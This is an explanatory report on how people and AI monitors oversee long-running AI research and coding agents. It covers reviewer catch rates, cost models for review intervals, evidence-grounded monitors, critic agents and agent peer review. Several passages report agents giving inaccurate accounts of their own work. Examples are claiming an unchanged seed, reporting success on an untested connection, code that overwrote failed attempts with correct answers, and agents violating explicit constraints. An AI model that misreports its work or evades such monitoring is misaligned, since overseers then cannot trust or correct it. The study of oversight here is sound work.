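Most participants who missed a defect had done some extra checking. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up members' charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code might not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Participants fixed this defect in 9 of 12 cases. Another program wrongly merged two classes if one began exactly when the other ended, and only 1 person in 12 fixed that. The 39% average therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

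More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. But there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and participants rated their own skill. The beginners' figure comes from 2 fixes in 12 tasks, so one more fix would have raised it to 25%. Experience with AI agents, as opposed to experience with Python, had no detectable effect. These results give some support for using reviewers who know the subject, but the subject here was programming, and even the advanced programmers failed to fix about four in ten defects.

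Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed the defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix it (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 for the defects they fixed and 3.49 for the others. A supervisor might therefore learn more by asking reviewers how closely they checked the work, compared with what they usually do, than by asking whether they are sure.

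Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. The longer average includes time spent repairing the code, and some people may have spent longer because they had already noticed something odd. The difference therefore doesn't show that five more minutes would have changed the outcome of the failed reviews.

Vigilance may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when they did a task with correct code in between. The latter group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the effect is real, reviewers on long projects may miss serious errors that come after days of good work.

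### A better display of the agent's work

Reviewers might do better if the agent's work were easier to inspect. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this question at Microsoft Research, each with 12 people. The agent, Magentic-UI, uses a web browser to answer questions and displays a record of its steps.

The first study used the standard display. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 answers were wrong. In six cases the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants in those cases noticed.

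The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the steps and 65% of the time with a list of requirements and assumptions. The comparison is rough because each format was used with different tasks. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. A supervisor who reads only an agent's plan and summaries could make the same mistake, because an agent can follow a sensible plan and still execute a step badly.

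For the third study, the researchers built a display that combined the list of requirements and assumptions with links to the evidence in the agent's record. Each participant judged eight answers, four with the standard display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Wrong answers recognised (reconstructed) | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
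| Time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The second row is derived from the accuracy figures and the average confidence ratings, and does not appear in the paper. Participants recognised as many wrong answers with the new display as with the standard one. Accuracy rose slightly only because two people rejected correct answers with the standard display and nobody did with the new one.

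Participants recognised wrong answers about 40 seconds faster, but with so few people, the data are also compatible with no improvement in speed. The evidence for a rise in confidence among those who accepted a wrong answer is slightly stronger, though the confidence interval only just excludes zero. An interface that saves time without catching more errors could still be worthwhile, but more confident reviewers may stop looking sooner or be less willing to ask for a second opinion.

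In the two sets of experiments, people spent a few minutes checking small programs and web searches. The results don't measure how often a physicist would find a wrong formula in a 70-page draft. It would be optimistic to assume experts do much better on harder material, given that Schwartz did not spot the wrong formula in his draft right away.

### Was an expert the only one looking?

Experts did the reviewing in the physics cases and the grading of Kosmos, so the errors they found did not necessarily require an expert to catch. Non-experts might have found them too if they had reviewed the work.

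This objection applies to some of the best-known examples. Schwartz discovered the fake uncertainty band, but a programmer who compared Schwartz's request with the plotting code could have seen that a variation was missing without knowing what the variation meant.

The notes on GPT-6 Astra's runs support the same conclusion. Of the 143 runs that originally failed, You and colleagues attribute 48% at least partly to a lack of rigorous reasoning and 34% to missing physical intuition, with some runs in both groups. Typical lapses in rigour were methods that broke on unusual inputs and checks that relied on the assumption they were supposed to test. A careful generalist might catch many of these. In a polymer task, for example, the agent claimed to have validated its method while its own appendix documented an unresolved problem, a contradiction that readers can see without knowing polymer physics.

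In a simulation of electrons in graphene, all three runs left out the way surrounding electrons weaken the external confining field. You et al. say that an inexperienced human might also have left this out. If people with some physics training would miss it, a generalist reading the log is unlikely to question it.

The physicists had also done the original research, so they knew the intended answer and the likely pitfalls. A physicist without that knowledge might miss some of the errors. The classification could also be wrong in the opposite direction, because nobody can count the errors that experts overlooked. At the Ai2 event, the journal editor Abraham Flaxman described a researcher who used an AI system to test algorithms from the researcher's own published papers. The system flagged an error in one of them. The researcher investigated, agreed and asked the journal to retract the paper,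 so an expert was needed to confirm the error but had not found it.

### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could answer the question by giving the same agent logs to domain experts, generalists and AI reviewers. The logs should come from real projects in which someone has since established the errors independently, for example by correcting a derivation or repeating an experiment. Some logs should contain no known error, because a reviewer who objects to everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The AI reviewers' training data must not include the published corrections.

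Each reviewer would have the same time limit and would have to say where the error is and why it is an error. The researchers should count vague remarks that the results look suspicious separately, since Nguyen's case suggests that such remarks may not be enough to get an agent unstuck. They would record the catch rate, false alarms and time taken for each kind of error. An error would count as needing an expert if experts found it fairly often and the other groups hardly ever did. It would also be useful to include experts from neighbouring fields and generalists with a checklist written by an expert, because both might be easier to find than a specialist.

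Comparing how often experts and generalists catch errors would take many hours of expert time. Suppose that experts catch 60% of a certain kind of error and generalists 30%. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), a study would need about 42 independent reviews in each group. If each review took eight hours, the expert group alone would need about 340 hours for that one kind of error.

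It would take less work to start with the 168 runs by GPT-6 Astra, which physicists have already labelled. Researchers could give the same material to generalists and to AI reviewers who have not seen the physicists' criteria. However, the runs lasted only about 75 minutes on average, and a person can read their records far more easily than those of an agent that has worked for two weeks.

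## How does the cost of oversight grow with the length of the task?

A two-week run is roughly 270 times as long as the 75-minute runs that the physicists read, but it is unclear whether it needs 270 times as much checking. No published study seems to have measured expert hours over a controlled range of task lengths. Dhanorkar and colleagues studied developers who mostly delegated small tasks, and they list oversight of longer tasks as a subject for future research.

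The closest design is a pilot in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours of active human time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. With Fable 5, they needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that Opus 4.6 users reached in eight. A better model can therefore nearly halve the human time a job needs. But everyone worked on the same task, so the pilot doesn't show how that time changes as tasks get longer. Researchers could find out by repeating it with jobs of, say, 10, 50 and 250 agent hours.

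Until somebody does, the best available approach is to calculate from a few simple assumptions. The resulting figures are estimates that haven't been checked against measurements.

### A simple cost model

Suppose an agent makes silent errors at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per hour of work. The probability that it gets through $T$ hours without one is $e^{-\lambda T}$. If an expert reviews the work only at the end, and any error sends the agent back to the start, the average number of attempts is one divided by that probability:

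$$\text{attempts} = e^{\lambda T}$$

Now let the expert review the work every $\tau$ hours. Each review costs $c$ expert hours and catches every error since the last one. On average an error occurs halfway between two reviews, and the agent has to redo the $\tau/2$ hours of work that came after it. Let $v$ be the value of an agent hour measured in expert hours, which covers both the computing bill and the delay. Supervision then costs, per agent hour,

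$$\frac{c}{\tau} + \frac{\lambda\tau v}{2}$$

The first term is the expert's time and the second is lost agent work. More frequent reviews raise the first and lower the second. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which happens at

$$\tau = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda v}}, \qquad \text{with a cost per agent hour of } \sqrt{2c\lambda v}$$

This cost per hour doesn't depend on $T$, so the total grows in proportion to the length of the project.

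John Young derived the same square root in 1974 when working out how often a computer that crashes at a constant rate should save its state. The analogy is imperfect because a silent error, unlike a crash, stays hidden until somebody reviews the work.

For example, a project might run for 200 agent hours with one silent error every 40 hours ($\lambda = 1/40$), half-hour reviews ($c = 0.5$), and agent time worth a tenth of expert time ($v = 0.1$). The best interval between reviews is then 20 hours. Ten reviews take 5 expert hours, and five errors waste 10 agent hours each. Those 50 agent hours are worth another 5 expert hours, so the total is 10 expert-hour equivalents.

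With a single review at the end, the agent would need $e^5$ (about 148) attempts. That is nearly 30,000 hours of work, or more than three years.

This comparison exaggerates the benefit of regular reviews, because it assumes that the agent goes back only as far as the error when reviews are regular but starts over when there is a single final review. If the expert can locate each error at the end and have the agent resume from there, a single final review takes about 53 expert-hour equivalents, including reviews of the repaired work. That is still five times the total for regular reviews, but far less than 148 attempts would require. If the agent instead has to redo everything since the last review after any error, the best interval between regular reviews falls to about 12 hours and their total rises from 10 to 18 expert-hour equivalents.

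The exact review interval doesn't matter much. In the original example, reviewing every 10 or every 40 hours raises the total only from 10 to 12.5. Because the total grows with the square root of the error rate, an agent that made a quarter as many errors would only halve it.

### Do errors arrive at a constant rate?

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that a constant rate of failure, or *constant hazard*, could explain why agents succeed less often as tasks get longer. An agent would then have a half-life. If it completes half of all one-hour tasks, it should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

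Ord used data from METR, which summarises each agent by its *50% time horizon*, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs, not how long the agent takes. Later evidence mostly counts against a single constant rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If errors occurred at random and at the same rate on every task, each run would be close to a coin toss, and only about 3% of tasks would have the same outcome all six times, compared with the roughly two thirds that did.

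Restarting the agent is therefore often pointless, because some tasks are beyond its ability however many times it tries. CLAX-PT's 33 stalled sessions look more like the result of such a task than of bad luck.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyze METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and also find that difficulty doesn't rise steadily with length. For AI models, tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder than tasks that take 2 minutes. With a constant hazard, an agent that solved 90% of two-minute tasks would solve only $0.9^{15}$, or about 21%, of the 30-minute ones.

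For longer tasks, each doubling of the time a human would need divides an agent's odds of success by roughly the same number. The odds fall more slowly than a constant hazard implies. If they halved with each doubling, for example, an agent would still succeed 20% of the time at four times its horizon, compared with 6% under a constant hazard.

OpenAI's figures for its own researchers show the same pattern. In November 2026, OpenAI estimated how often agents completed research tasks without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results for two bands of tasks, grouped by how long a human was estimated to need. The last row of the table squares the rate in the first row, assuming that tasks in the longer band are twice as long.

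| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| 4 to 8 hours, if the hazard were constant | 5% | 21% |

Agents did much better on the longer tasks than they would have if the risk of failure had stayed constant throughout a task. But researchers may give agents a long task only when it looks suitable. OpenAI cautions that changes in which tasks researchers delegate could also explain part of the improvement since March. The kind of task seems to matter more than its length. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

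These success rates also don't measure silent errors directly. For its earlier figures, published in September, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. A plausible mistake that nobody noticed could easily have counted as a success.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems and recorded the earliest fault that led to each failure. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run.

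This is weaker evidence than it appears that early steps are more error-prone, because the first of several errors usually comes early even when the error rate is constant. With a constant rate and an average of about 3.7 errors per run, the median first error would come 18% of the way through. Only about one run in 40 would then have no errors. If the systems succeeded much more often than that, errors did cluster near the start. Claude annotated the runs and rated its confidence as high for only 38 of the 95. Most runs were also short, with a median of 33 steps in one group and 9 in another.

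Still, more than half of the faults arose in the first quarter of the run. Evenly spaced reviews would leave many of them in place longer than necessary, so a supervisor should probably hold the first review early, for instance once the agent has chosen an approach.

None of this evidence covers projects that last weeks. METR considers its horizons unreliable above 16 hours and last updated them in May 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at about 4.9 hours, with a confidence interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. The newest models have no usable estimate. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects that take weeks. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model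 capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

Users are giving agents more long tasks even though better measurements are not yet available. According to The Next Web, OpenAI found that requests to its Codex agent for tasks of eight or more hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

### What makes the cost grow faster or slower

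How the cost grows depends much more on the other assumptions than on the exact error rate. In the table, each of those assumptions changes in turn, while $\lambda = 1/40$ and $v = 0.1$ stay fixed. All figures are in expert-hour equivalents.

| Assumption | 200 agent hours | 400 agent hours |
|---|---|---|
| One half-hour check settles whether the output is right | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Regular reviews catch every error | 10 | 20 |
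| Each review catches 39% of the errors present | 20 | 41 |
| Experts must also untangle work built on errors | 20 | 40 |
| Later reviews take longer | 16 | 41 |
| One final review; the agent resumes from each error | 53 | 206 |
| One final review; the agent starts again after any error | 3,000 | 890,000 |

The first row covers outputs whose checking time doesn't depend on how long the agent worked. An agent might spend a month finding the factors of a large number, but anyone can check them in a moment by multiplying. Lean proofs are nearly as easy to check, since nobody has to read the millions of lines of proof, although somebody still has to check the statement and its definitions. For these tasks, the supervision needed grows more slowly than the length of the project and may not grow at all.

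Reviewers usually miss some errors. In the Python experiment in *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed 39% of silent defects. If reviews are $\tau$ hours apart and each catches a fraction $p$ of the errors present, an error survives for $\tau(1/p - 1/2)$ hours on average, compared with $\tau/2$ for a perfect reviewer. At 39%, the best interval between reviews falls from 20 hours to about 10, and the total cost doubles. The cost still grows in proportion to the length of the task, but the finished project has roughly a one in three chance of containing an error that no review caught.

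That calculation is too optimistic because it treats each review as an independent chance to catch an error. A reviewer who lacks the relevant knowledge will miss the same error every time. Suppose the reviewer can't recognize one error in five. A 200-hour project would then contain one such error on average and have a 37% chance of containing none, however many times the same person reviewed it. For a 400-hour project, the chance of containing none would be 14%.

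To keep a longer project as safe as a shorter one, a supervisor needs more reviews and also additional reviewers with different blind spots. If each extra reviewer independently caught a fixed share of the remaining errors, the number of reviewers needed would grow with the logarithm of the project's length. Total review time would then grow somewhat faster than the project's length.

The fourth row accounts for errors that spread. It assumes that an expert needs 18 minutes to correct each agent hour built on an error, which is equivalent to raising $v$ from 0.1 to 0.4. The best interval is again 10 hours. Expert time still grows linearly with the length of the task as long as experts catch every error at the next review, because errors can spread only until then.

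Without regular reviews, an expert has to wait for a fault to show symptoms. In the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the median gap between a fault and its visible symptom was 67% of the run. If that fraction held for longer projects, a project twice as long would have twice as many errors, and each would contaminate twice as much work. The cost would then grow with the square of the length, as it does in the sixth row of the table. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* that misunderstandings between developers and coding agents persisted across neighbouring sessions in the same project.

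Going back to a saved state often isn't enough to repair an error. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs, but that in 56 the fault was in a plan or policy the agent would have followed again. Someone then has to work out what is wrong with the plan, as Schwartz did with the jet functions. If that takes three expert hours per error, the five errors in the 200-hour example take 15 hours, more than everything else in the example combined. The time spent on diagnosis also grows in proportion to the length of the task, but faster agents and cheaper computing would save little of it.

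The fifth row covers reviews that get longer as the project's history accumulates. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an overseer has to keep track of the agent's multi-step plan, current state and earlier actions, which strains working memory. Suppose that every 100 agent hours of history adds half an hour to each review. With reviews every 20 hours, review time alone is 10.5 hours for the 200-hour project but 31 hours for the 400-hour one. If the expert reviews less often as the project goes on, total oversight time eventually grows with the project's length to the power of 1.5 instead of 2. Good notes or the expert's growing familiarity with the project could keep reviews short, so this effect may be weaker in practice.

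The half-hour review is probably the least realistic number in the example, because a reviewer has more to read after 20 hours of work than after 5. If each agent hour adds three minutes of reading, the 200-hour project needs another 10 expert hours, no matter how often the expert reviews the work.

Schwartz's project gives a rough comparison. He spent 50 to 60 hours over two weeks, which is 9 to 11 minutes per agent hour even if a single agent had run day and night, compared with a minute and a half in the example. His hours include work on the prose and figures, but an expert who used the example's numbers to budget for a similar project would need at least six times the hours planned.

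### Reviewing only part of the work

In the cost model, the expert reviews everything. An expert could save time by reviewing only the parts most likely to be wrong, if the agent gave a useful indication of which parts those are.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, tested this idea on clinical audits in *READY or Not* (2026). In one type of case, the agent searches a patient's record to decide whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and states how confident it is in its verdict. An oversight policy then determines which verdicts to accept and which to send to a clinician. The researchers chose the cheapest policy that reached a target reliability on one set of cases, then tested it unchanged on another set.

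One study ran 16 agent systems on 750 cases. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed clinicians to review 39.2% of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed them to review 29.6%. Over 1,000 audits, GPT-5.4 would need 96 more reviews, or 24 more hours of a clinician's time at an assumed 15 minutes each. Sonnet 5 needed less review despite being slightly less accurate, presumably because its stated confidence was a better guide to its mistakes.

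The amount of review also depends on the reviewers. A simple calculation shows how strongly. Suppose clinicians review a randomly chosen share $h$ of GPT-5.4's cases and reach the right verdict with probability $r$. The combined accuracy is 76% when

$$0.728\,(1-h) + r\,h = 0.76$$

Perfect clinicians would need to review 12% of the cases. The share would rise to 19% if they were right 90% of the time, and to 44% if they were right 80% of the time. At 76%, they would have to review every case. The shares in the READY study are not directly comparable, because its policies choose cases by confidence and have to pass a statistical test on new cases. But the calculation shows that adding review hours does not compensate well for inaccurate reviewers when the target is close to the reviewers' own accuracy.

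The clinical audits don't vary systematically in length, and none depends on another. In a long project, an agent may be fully confident in an early choice that ruins all the later work, and reviewers working selectively would then spend the least time on the work that most needs attention.

Data from everyday use show that people already review selectively. Experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent approve fewer individual steps than new users but interrupt it more often, in 9% of turns instead of 5%. This could mean that they have replaced routine approvals with closer attention to signs of trouble, but it could also mean that they give the agent longer pieces of work, so each turn contains more opportunities for error. Turns about 1.8 times as long would produce the same rise in interruptions even if experienced users watched no more closely than new ones.

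Coding agents seem to need someone watching them. In logs of 20,574 coding sessions, Tang and colleagues identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer pushed back against something an agent had done. Only 9.33% of these episodes were visibly resolved in the logs, and 91.49% of those required an explicit correction by the user. The second figure is less striking than it looks because the researchers included only problems that a developer had complained about, not errors that the agent fixed by itself or that nobody noticed.

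The problems in these logs mostly wasted effort and reduced trust, and fewer than one episode in ten caused irreversible damage. Problems became less frequent over time, but a growing share of them were violations of explicit constraints and inaccurate reports by agents about their own work. This shift is a problem for anyone who hopes to cut review time by reading summaries. The logs are also limited evidence about long projects, since the median session with most of the agents had only one to five messages from the user.

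### How many agents can one person supervise?

An expert who supervises several projects at once cares less about the cost of one than about how many they can handle. Research on human-robot interaction has a measure for this. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich called it *fan-out*, the number of robots one person can operate at the same time. If a robot can work usefully for $N$ hours on its own and then needs $I$ hours of attention, then

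$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{N+I}{I} = \frac{N}{I} + 1$$

In the 200-hour example, the agent works for 20 hours and then needs half an hour of review, so the fan-out is 41. An expert could apparently supervise 41 agents, reviewing one while the other 40 work.

That number is far too high, partly because agents work nights and weekends and experts generally don't. An agent that runs all 168 hours of the week needs 8.4 reviews, which take 4.2 hours of expert time, so one expert working a 40-hour week could keep up with nine agents. A sensible number is lower, because reviewing nine agents would take 38 of those 40 hours, and an agent that reached a checkpoint on Friday evening would have to wait until Monday or carry on unreviewed.

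Fan-out also falls over the life of a project if reviews get longer. Under the assumption in the table, a review at agent hour 200 takes an hour and a half. Each agent would then need 12.6 expert hours a week, and the expert could supervise only three agents. If each agent needed the 25 to 30 hours a week that Schwartz spent on his first project, the expert could supervise only one.

OpenAI's researchers already run more agents than that. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that more than two thirds of these researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents running at once. If the peaks include subagents (agents started by other agents), as OpenAI's September figures did, they overstate how many separate jobs each person was supervising. They also don't show how many agents a person can supervise well.

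In October, agents ran for a combined average of 5.7 workdays, or about 46 hours, per researcher per day. A researcher who spent eight hours a day supervising them would have about 10 minutes for each agent hour. At a minute and a half per agent hour, as in the 200-hour example, supervision would take a little over an hour a day. At the rate Schwartz needed, it would take seven or eight hours, leaving almost no time for the researcher's own work.

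## Can AI reviewers and better procedures save expert hours?

An expert with 10 minutes for each agent hour cannot read everything that several agents produce. Another AI system could do some of the reading, but this saves time only if its output is quicker to check than the work itself. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, in which 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

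### Monitors that attach evidence

A monitor reads the record of an agent's work and picks out decisions a person should review. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as monitors on three sets of 100 software cases.

In the first set, the researchers deleted requirements from a program's instructions, and the monitor had to find the program behaviour that the instructions no longer specified. In the second, they planted five errors in each program, each of which changed the documented behaviour but passed all the existing tests. The third set used real coding sessions in which the user eventually objected to a decision. The researchers cut the record off just before the objection, and the monitor had to work out which decision the user would object to.

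Each model worked once from the raw material and once from an "evidence-grounded behavior graph". A program builds this graph without using AI. It groups each action with the request that led to it and its result, then links related groups. It also keeps a pointer to the original message or line of code, so an expert who doubts a warning can go straight to the evidence.

The graph mostly helped monitors locate errors. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the score for locating the planted errors rose from 0.46 to 0.67 out of 1, but the score for explaining what had changed stayed at 0.60. On the real sessions, the best combination of model and method scored only 0.52 for identifying what the user later objected to.

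Monitors did worse on longer records. When working from raw records, they cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest third of sessions and 42% of the longest third, averaged over three models. Using the graph raised the rate in the longest third by about 11 percentage points. Even in that third, the median record was only about 86,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), far less than a two-week project would produce.

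Better retrieval would fix only some of the failures. The monitor had the relevant evidence but misjudged it in 69% to 81% of the failures on the first two sets and in all of the failures on the real sessions. Similarly, Nguyen's agent had found the right code path but passed it over.

Experts also have to read false alarms. In a separate test, half the sessions contained a decision that the user should have been told about. GLM-5.3 with the graph flagged 54% of these sessions and 16% of the others. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% of the sessions with such a decision and 84% of those without one, so its warnings did little to distinguish between them.

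In practice, probably fewer than half of sessions have problems. The table applies GLM-5.3's rates to 1,000 sessions, assuming that one in 20 has a serious problem.

| | Serious problem | No serious problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 27 | 152 | 179 |
| Not flagged | 23 | 798 | 821 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

An expert who read only the flagged sessions would read 82% less, but about 85% of the warnings would be false, and the expert would miss 23 of the 50 problems.

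### Five research cases

Sun and colleagues also built the method into OpenAI's Codex. At set points, such as before carrying out a plan or reporting a result, Codex had to inspect the evidence and record an assessment. They ran each of five small research tasks twice, once with these reviews and once without.

| Task | Without the review | With the review |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a classifier setting; the plan does not rank accuracy against recall (the share of true cases found) | Chose accuracy and explained the assumption afterwards | Asked the user, who chose accuracy |
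| Compare two search methods; a backup program changes how random numbers are generated | Said it had used the same configuration and seed | Restored the original seeding and reran; same method won |
| Choose a model; one candidate uses extra training data | Adopted it for a gain of 3.3 percentage points | Found that 8 of the 80 extra samples came from the validation data; kept the baseline |
| Check that a program can reach an online service | Reported success | Reported that the responses were stored copies and the live connection was untested |
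| Compare two training methods | Recommended the one with the higher score | Reported that it had had 99 tuning runs against 1 |

The third case was the only one in which the review changed which configuration Codex delivered. In the other four, it mainly changed what the user knew, which can matter just as much, for example if someone is about to rely on the online service.

The researchers built the tasks around problems that other people had already documented, so five out of five is not a catch rate. Someone with good general training in machine learning could also have caught all five, whereas catching the wrong jet functions in Schwartz's calculation required some knowledge of physics. The study measured detection and did not time the users, so it does not show how many expert hours such a system would save.

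### Do warnings make reviews shorter?

In one commercial setting, AI findings made reviews longer. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) describes five reviewers who checked AI-made product videos for errors. On the same 60 videos, the median review took 4.1 minutes with AI findings on the screen and 2.9 minutes without them.

The reviewers also marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes when they saw the AI findings and 26% when they didn't. The comparison is rough, because the 58% is based on majority verdicts and the 26% is an average over individual reviewers. The findings may have exposed real errors that people had overlooked, or people may have accepted too many of the findings. Either way, warnings save time only if the reviewer skips most of the unflagged work.

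People don't readily limit themselves to checking only part of an AI system's work. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), domain experts were supposed to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. Most began by grading all the tests themselves. They decided to check a subset, such as tests with no points or full points, only after reflecting on what they were doing. A good review procedure should therefore specify what the expert doesn't have to read.

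An agent could also learn when to ask for approval. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) presents a coding agent that asks less often as a developer approves similar actions, and more often after rejections. In a test on 11 file changes with a simulated cautious user, an AI judge rated four of the changes as needing approval. Hedwig stopped for all four and for two others, while Claude Code, working from written rules, stopped for only two of the four.

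The weakness of this approach is that it treats an approval as a sign that somebody checked the change. If a tired developer approves five bad changes without reading them, Hedwig learns to stop requesting approval for changes of that kind.

### Critics that steer the agent

A critic gives its advice directly to the working agent, so no expert has to read it. In *Cadence*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested a critic that adjusts how often it inspects the work. The first inspection comes after five steps. If the work is going reasonably well, the critic comments and lengthens the interval by two steps, up to a maximum of 20. If the agent is going badly wrong, the critic discards the proposed step before it runs, makes the agent try again and returns to the five-step interval.

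The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and the critic on GPT-5.2. The agent fixed 17.0% of 300 software bugs alone and 42.3% with the critic. In a second agent program, the rate rose from 24.0% to 39.7% with the critic.

Some of the gain probably came from pairing a weak agent with a stronger model. When the agent ran on GPT-5-mini, which fixed 48.3% of the bugs without a critic, the critic added only 4.7 points. Wang, Ye and colleagues suggest that shorter runs also gave the critic fewer chances to help. All of these models are now old, so the size of the gain is weak evidence of how much a critic would help current agents.

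The adaptive schedule used fewer inspections but did not catch noticeably more errors. A version that inspected every five steps fixed 42.0% of the bugs with 8.0 inspections per task, while the adaptive version needed 5.9. A human supervisor could follow the same rule by lengthening the gap after each clean checkpoint review, which would save about a quarter of the reviews if the ratio carried over. However, a review that misses a silent error also looks clean, so the supervisor would wait longer before the next review even though an error was present.

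Simple rules did worse. An earlier monitor that looked for loops and stalled progress gave no guidance in 35 of the 152 tasks that failed under it. In those runs the agent had typically changed the wrong code or fixed only part of the bug, and its behaviour didn't look unusual. The stall rule Nguyen adopted after CLAX-PT would also miss failures like these.

The remaining failures show where human help might still be needed. Excluding runs that ran out of steps, there were 284 failures, and the researchers attributed each to the critic or the agent.

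| Cause of failure | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Critic misdiagnosed the problem | 76 | 26.8% |
| Critic found the problem but gave poor advice | 65 | 22.9% |
| Run ended before the first inspection | 23 | 8.1% |
| *Critic, total* | *164* | *57.7%* |
| Agent carried out good advice only in part | 112 | 39.4% |
| Agent ignored good advice | 8 | 2.8% |
| *Agent, total* | *120* | *42.3%* |

The researchers blamed the agent only if the advice had been timely and correct, so they attributed cases where both were at fault to the critic. The largest category is good advice that the agent followed incompletely. An expert who supplies the right diagnosis should therefore allow time to check that the agent acted on all of it.

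AI critics are cheap compared with experts. In *Steer, Don't Solve* (Gandhi, Xie and colleagues, 2026), using Claude Opus 4.6 as a critic for a much weaker agent raised the share of bugs fixed from 8.8% to 26.8%. The cost per task rose from $0.05 to $0.28, which is about $1.28 for each additional bug fixed. The researchers also trained small critics to give general guidance without writing commands, and these raised the success rates of six agents by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points.

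In both studies, hidden tests determined which bugs the agent had fixed. Research projects often have no such tests. A critic might make the work better on average, but someone would still have to check which results were right.

### Reviewing 936 AI-written studies

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) summarises the results of an experiment that tested how well AI agents review one another's research. Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, a platform for discussing research papers, led the experiment. Over 12 weeks, 35 laboratories ran 936 agents, which wrote 936 studies. People chose the topics and provided hardware and budgets, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Most of the studies were experiments on small language models, so another agent could check the results by running code.

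One laboratory's agents founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. Reviewers who read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they made the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because their authors had disclosed the limitation. The reviewers' objections therefore barely helped distinguish the broken drafts from the corrected ones.

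Running code made the criticisms more useful. An editor turned 276 of them into scripts and ran the scripts on the original data. Of the 156 criticisms that reviewers had called major, 77 (49%) overturned the main conclusion, as did 24 (20%) of the 120 they had called minor. An expert who read only the major criticisms would have missed nearly a quarter of the 101 that overturned a main conclusion.

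These results show that running a check can settle disputes that would otherwise need a person. They don't measure what share of flaws reviewers who run code catch, because nobody knows how many flaws the 276 criticisms missed. The two sets of results also come from different papers.

Reading the code without running it also helped. An agent acting as editor examined three submissions and within 15 minutes found a serious problem in each. One program overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) similarly found that papers written by three AI agents scored 0.42 to 0.86 points lower when the reviewers could see the code and outputs as well as the text.

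Agents were much worse at interpretation. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof of no effect. Agents also plotted thousands of errors caused by a limit on server requests and interpreted them as a "collapse" in performance. Anyone who knew how the servers worked could have corrected that mistake, but an equivalent one in another field might need a specialist to correct it.

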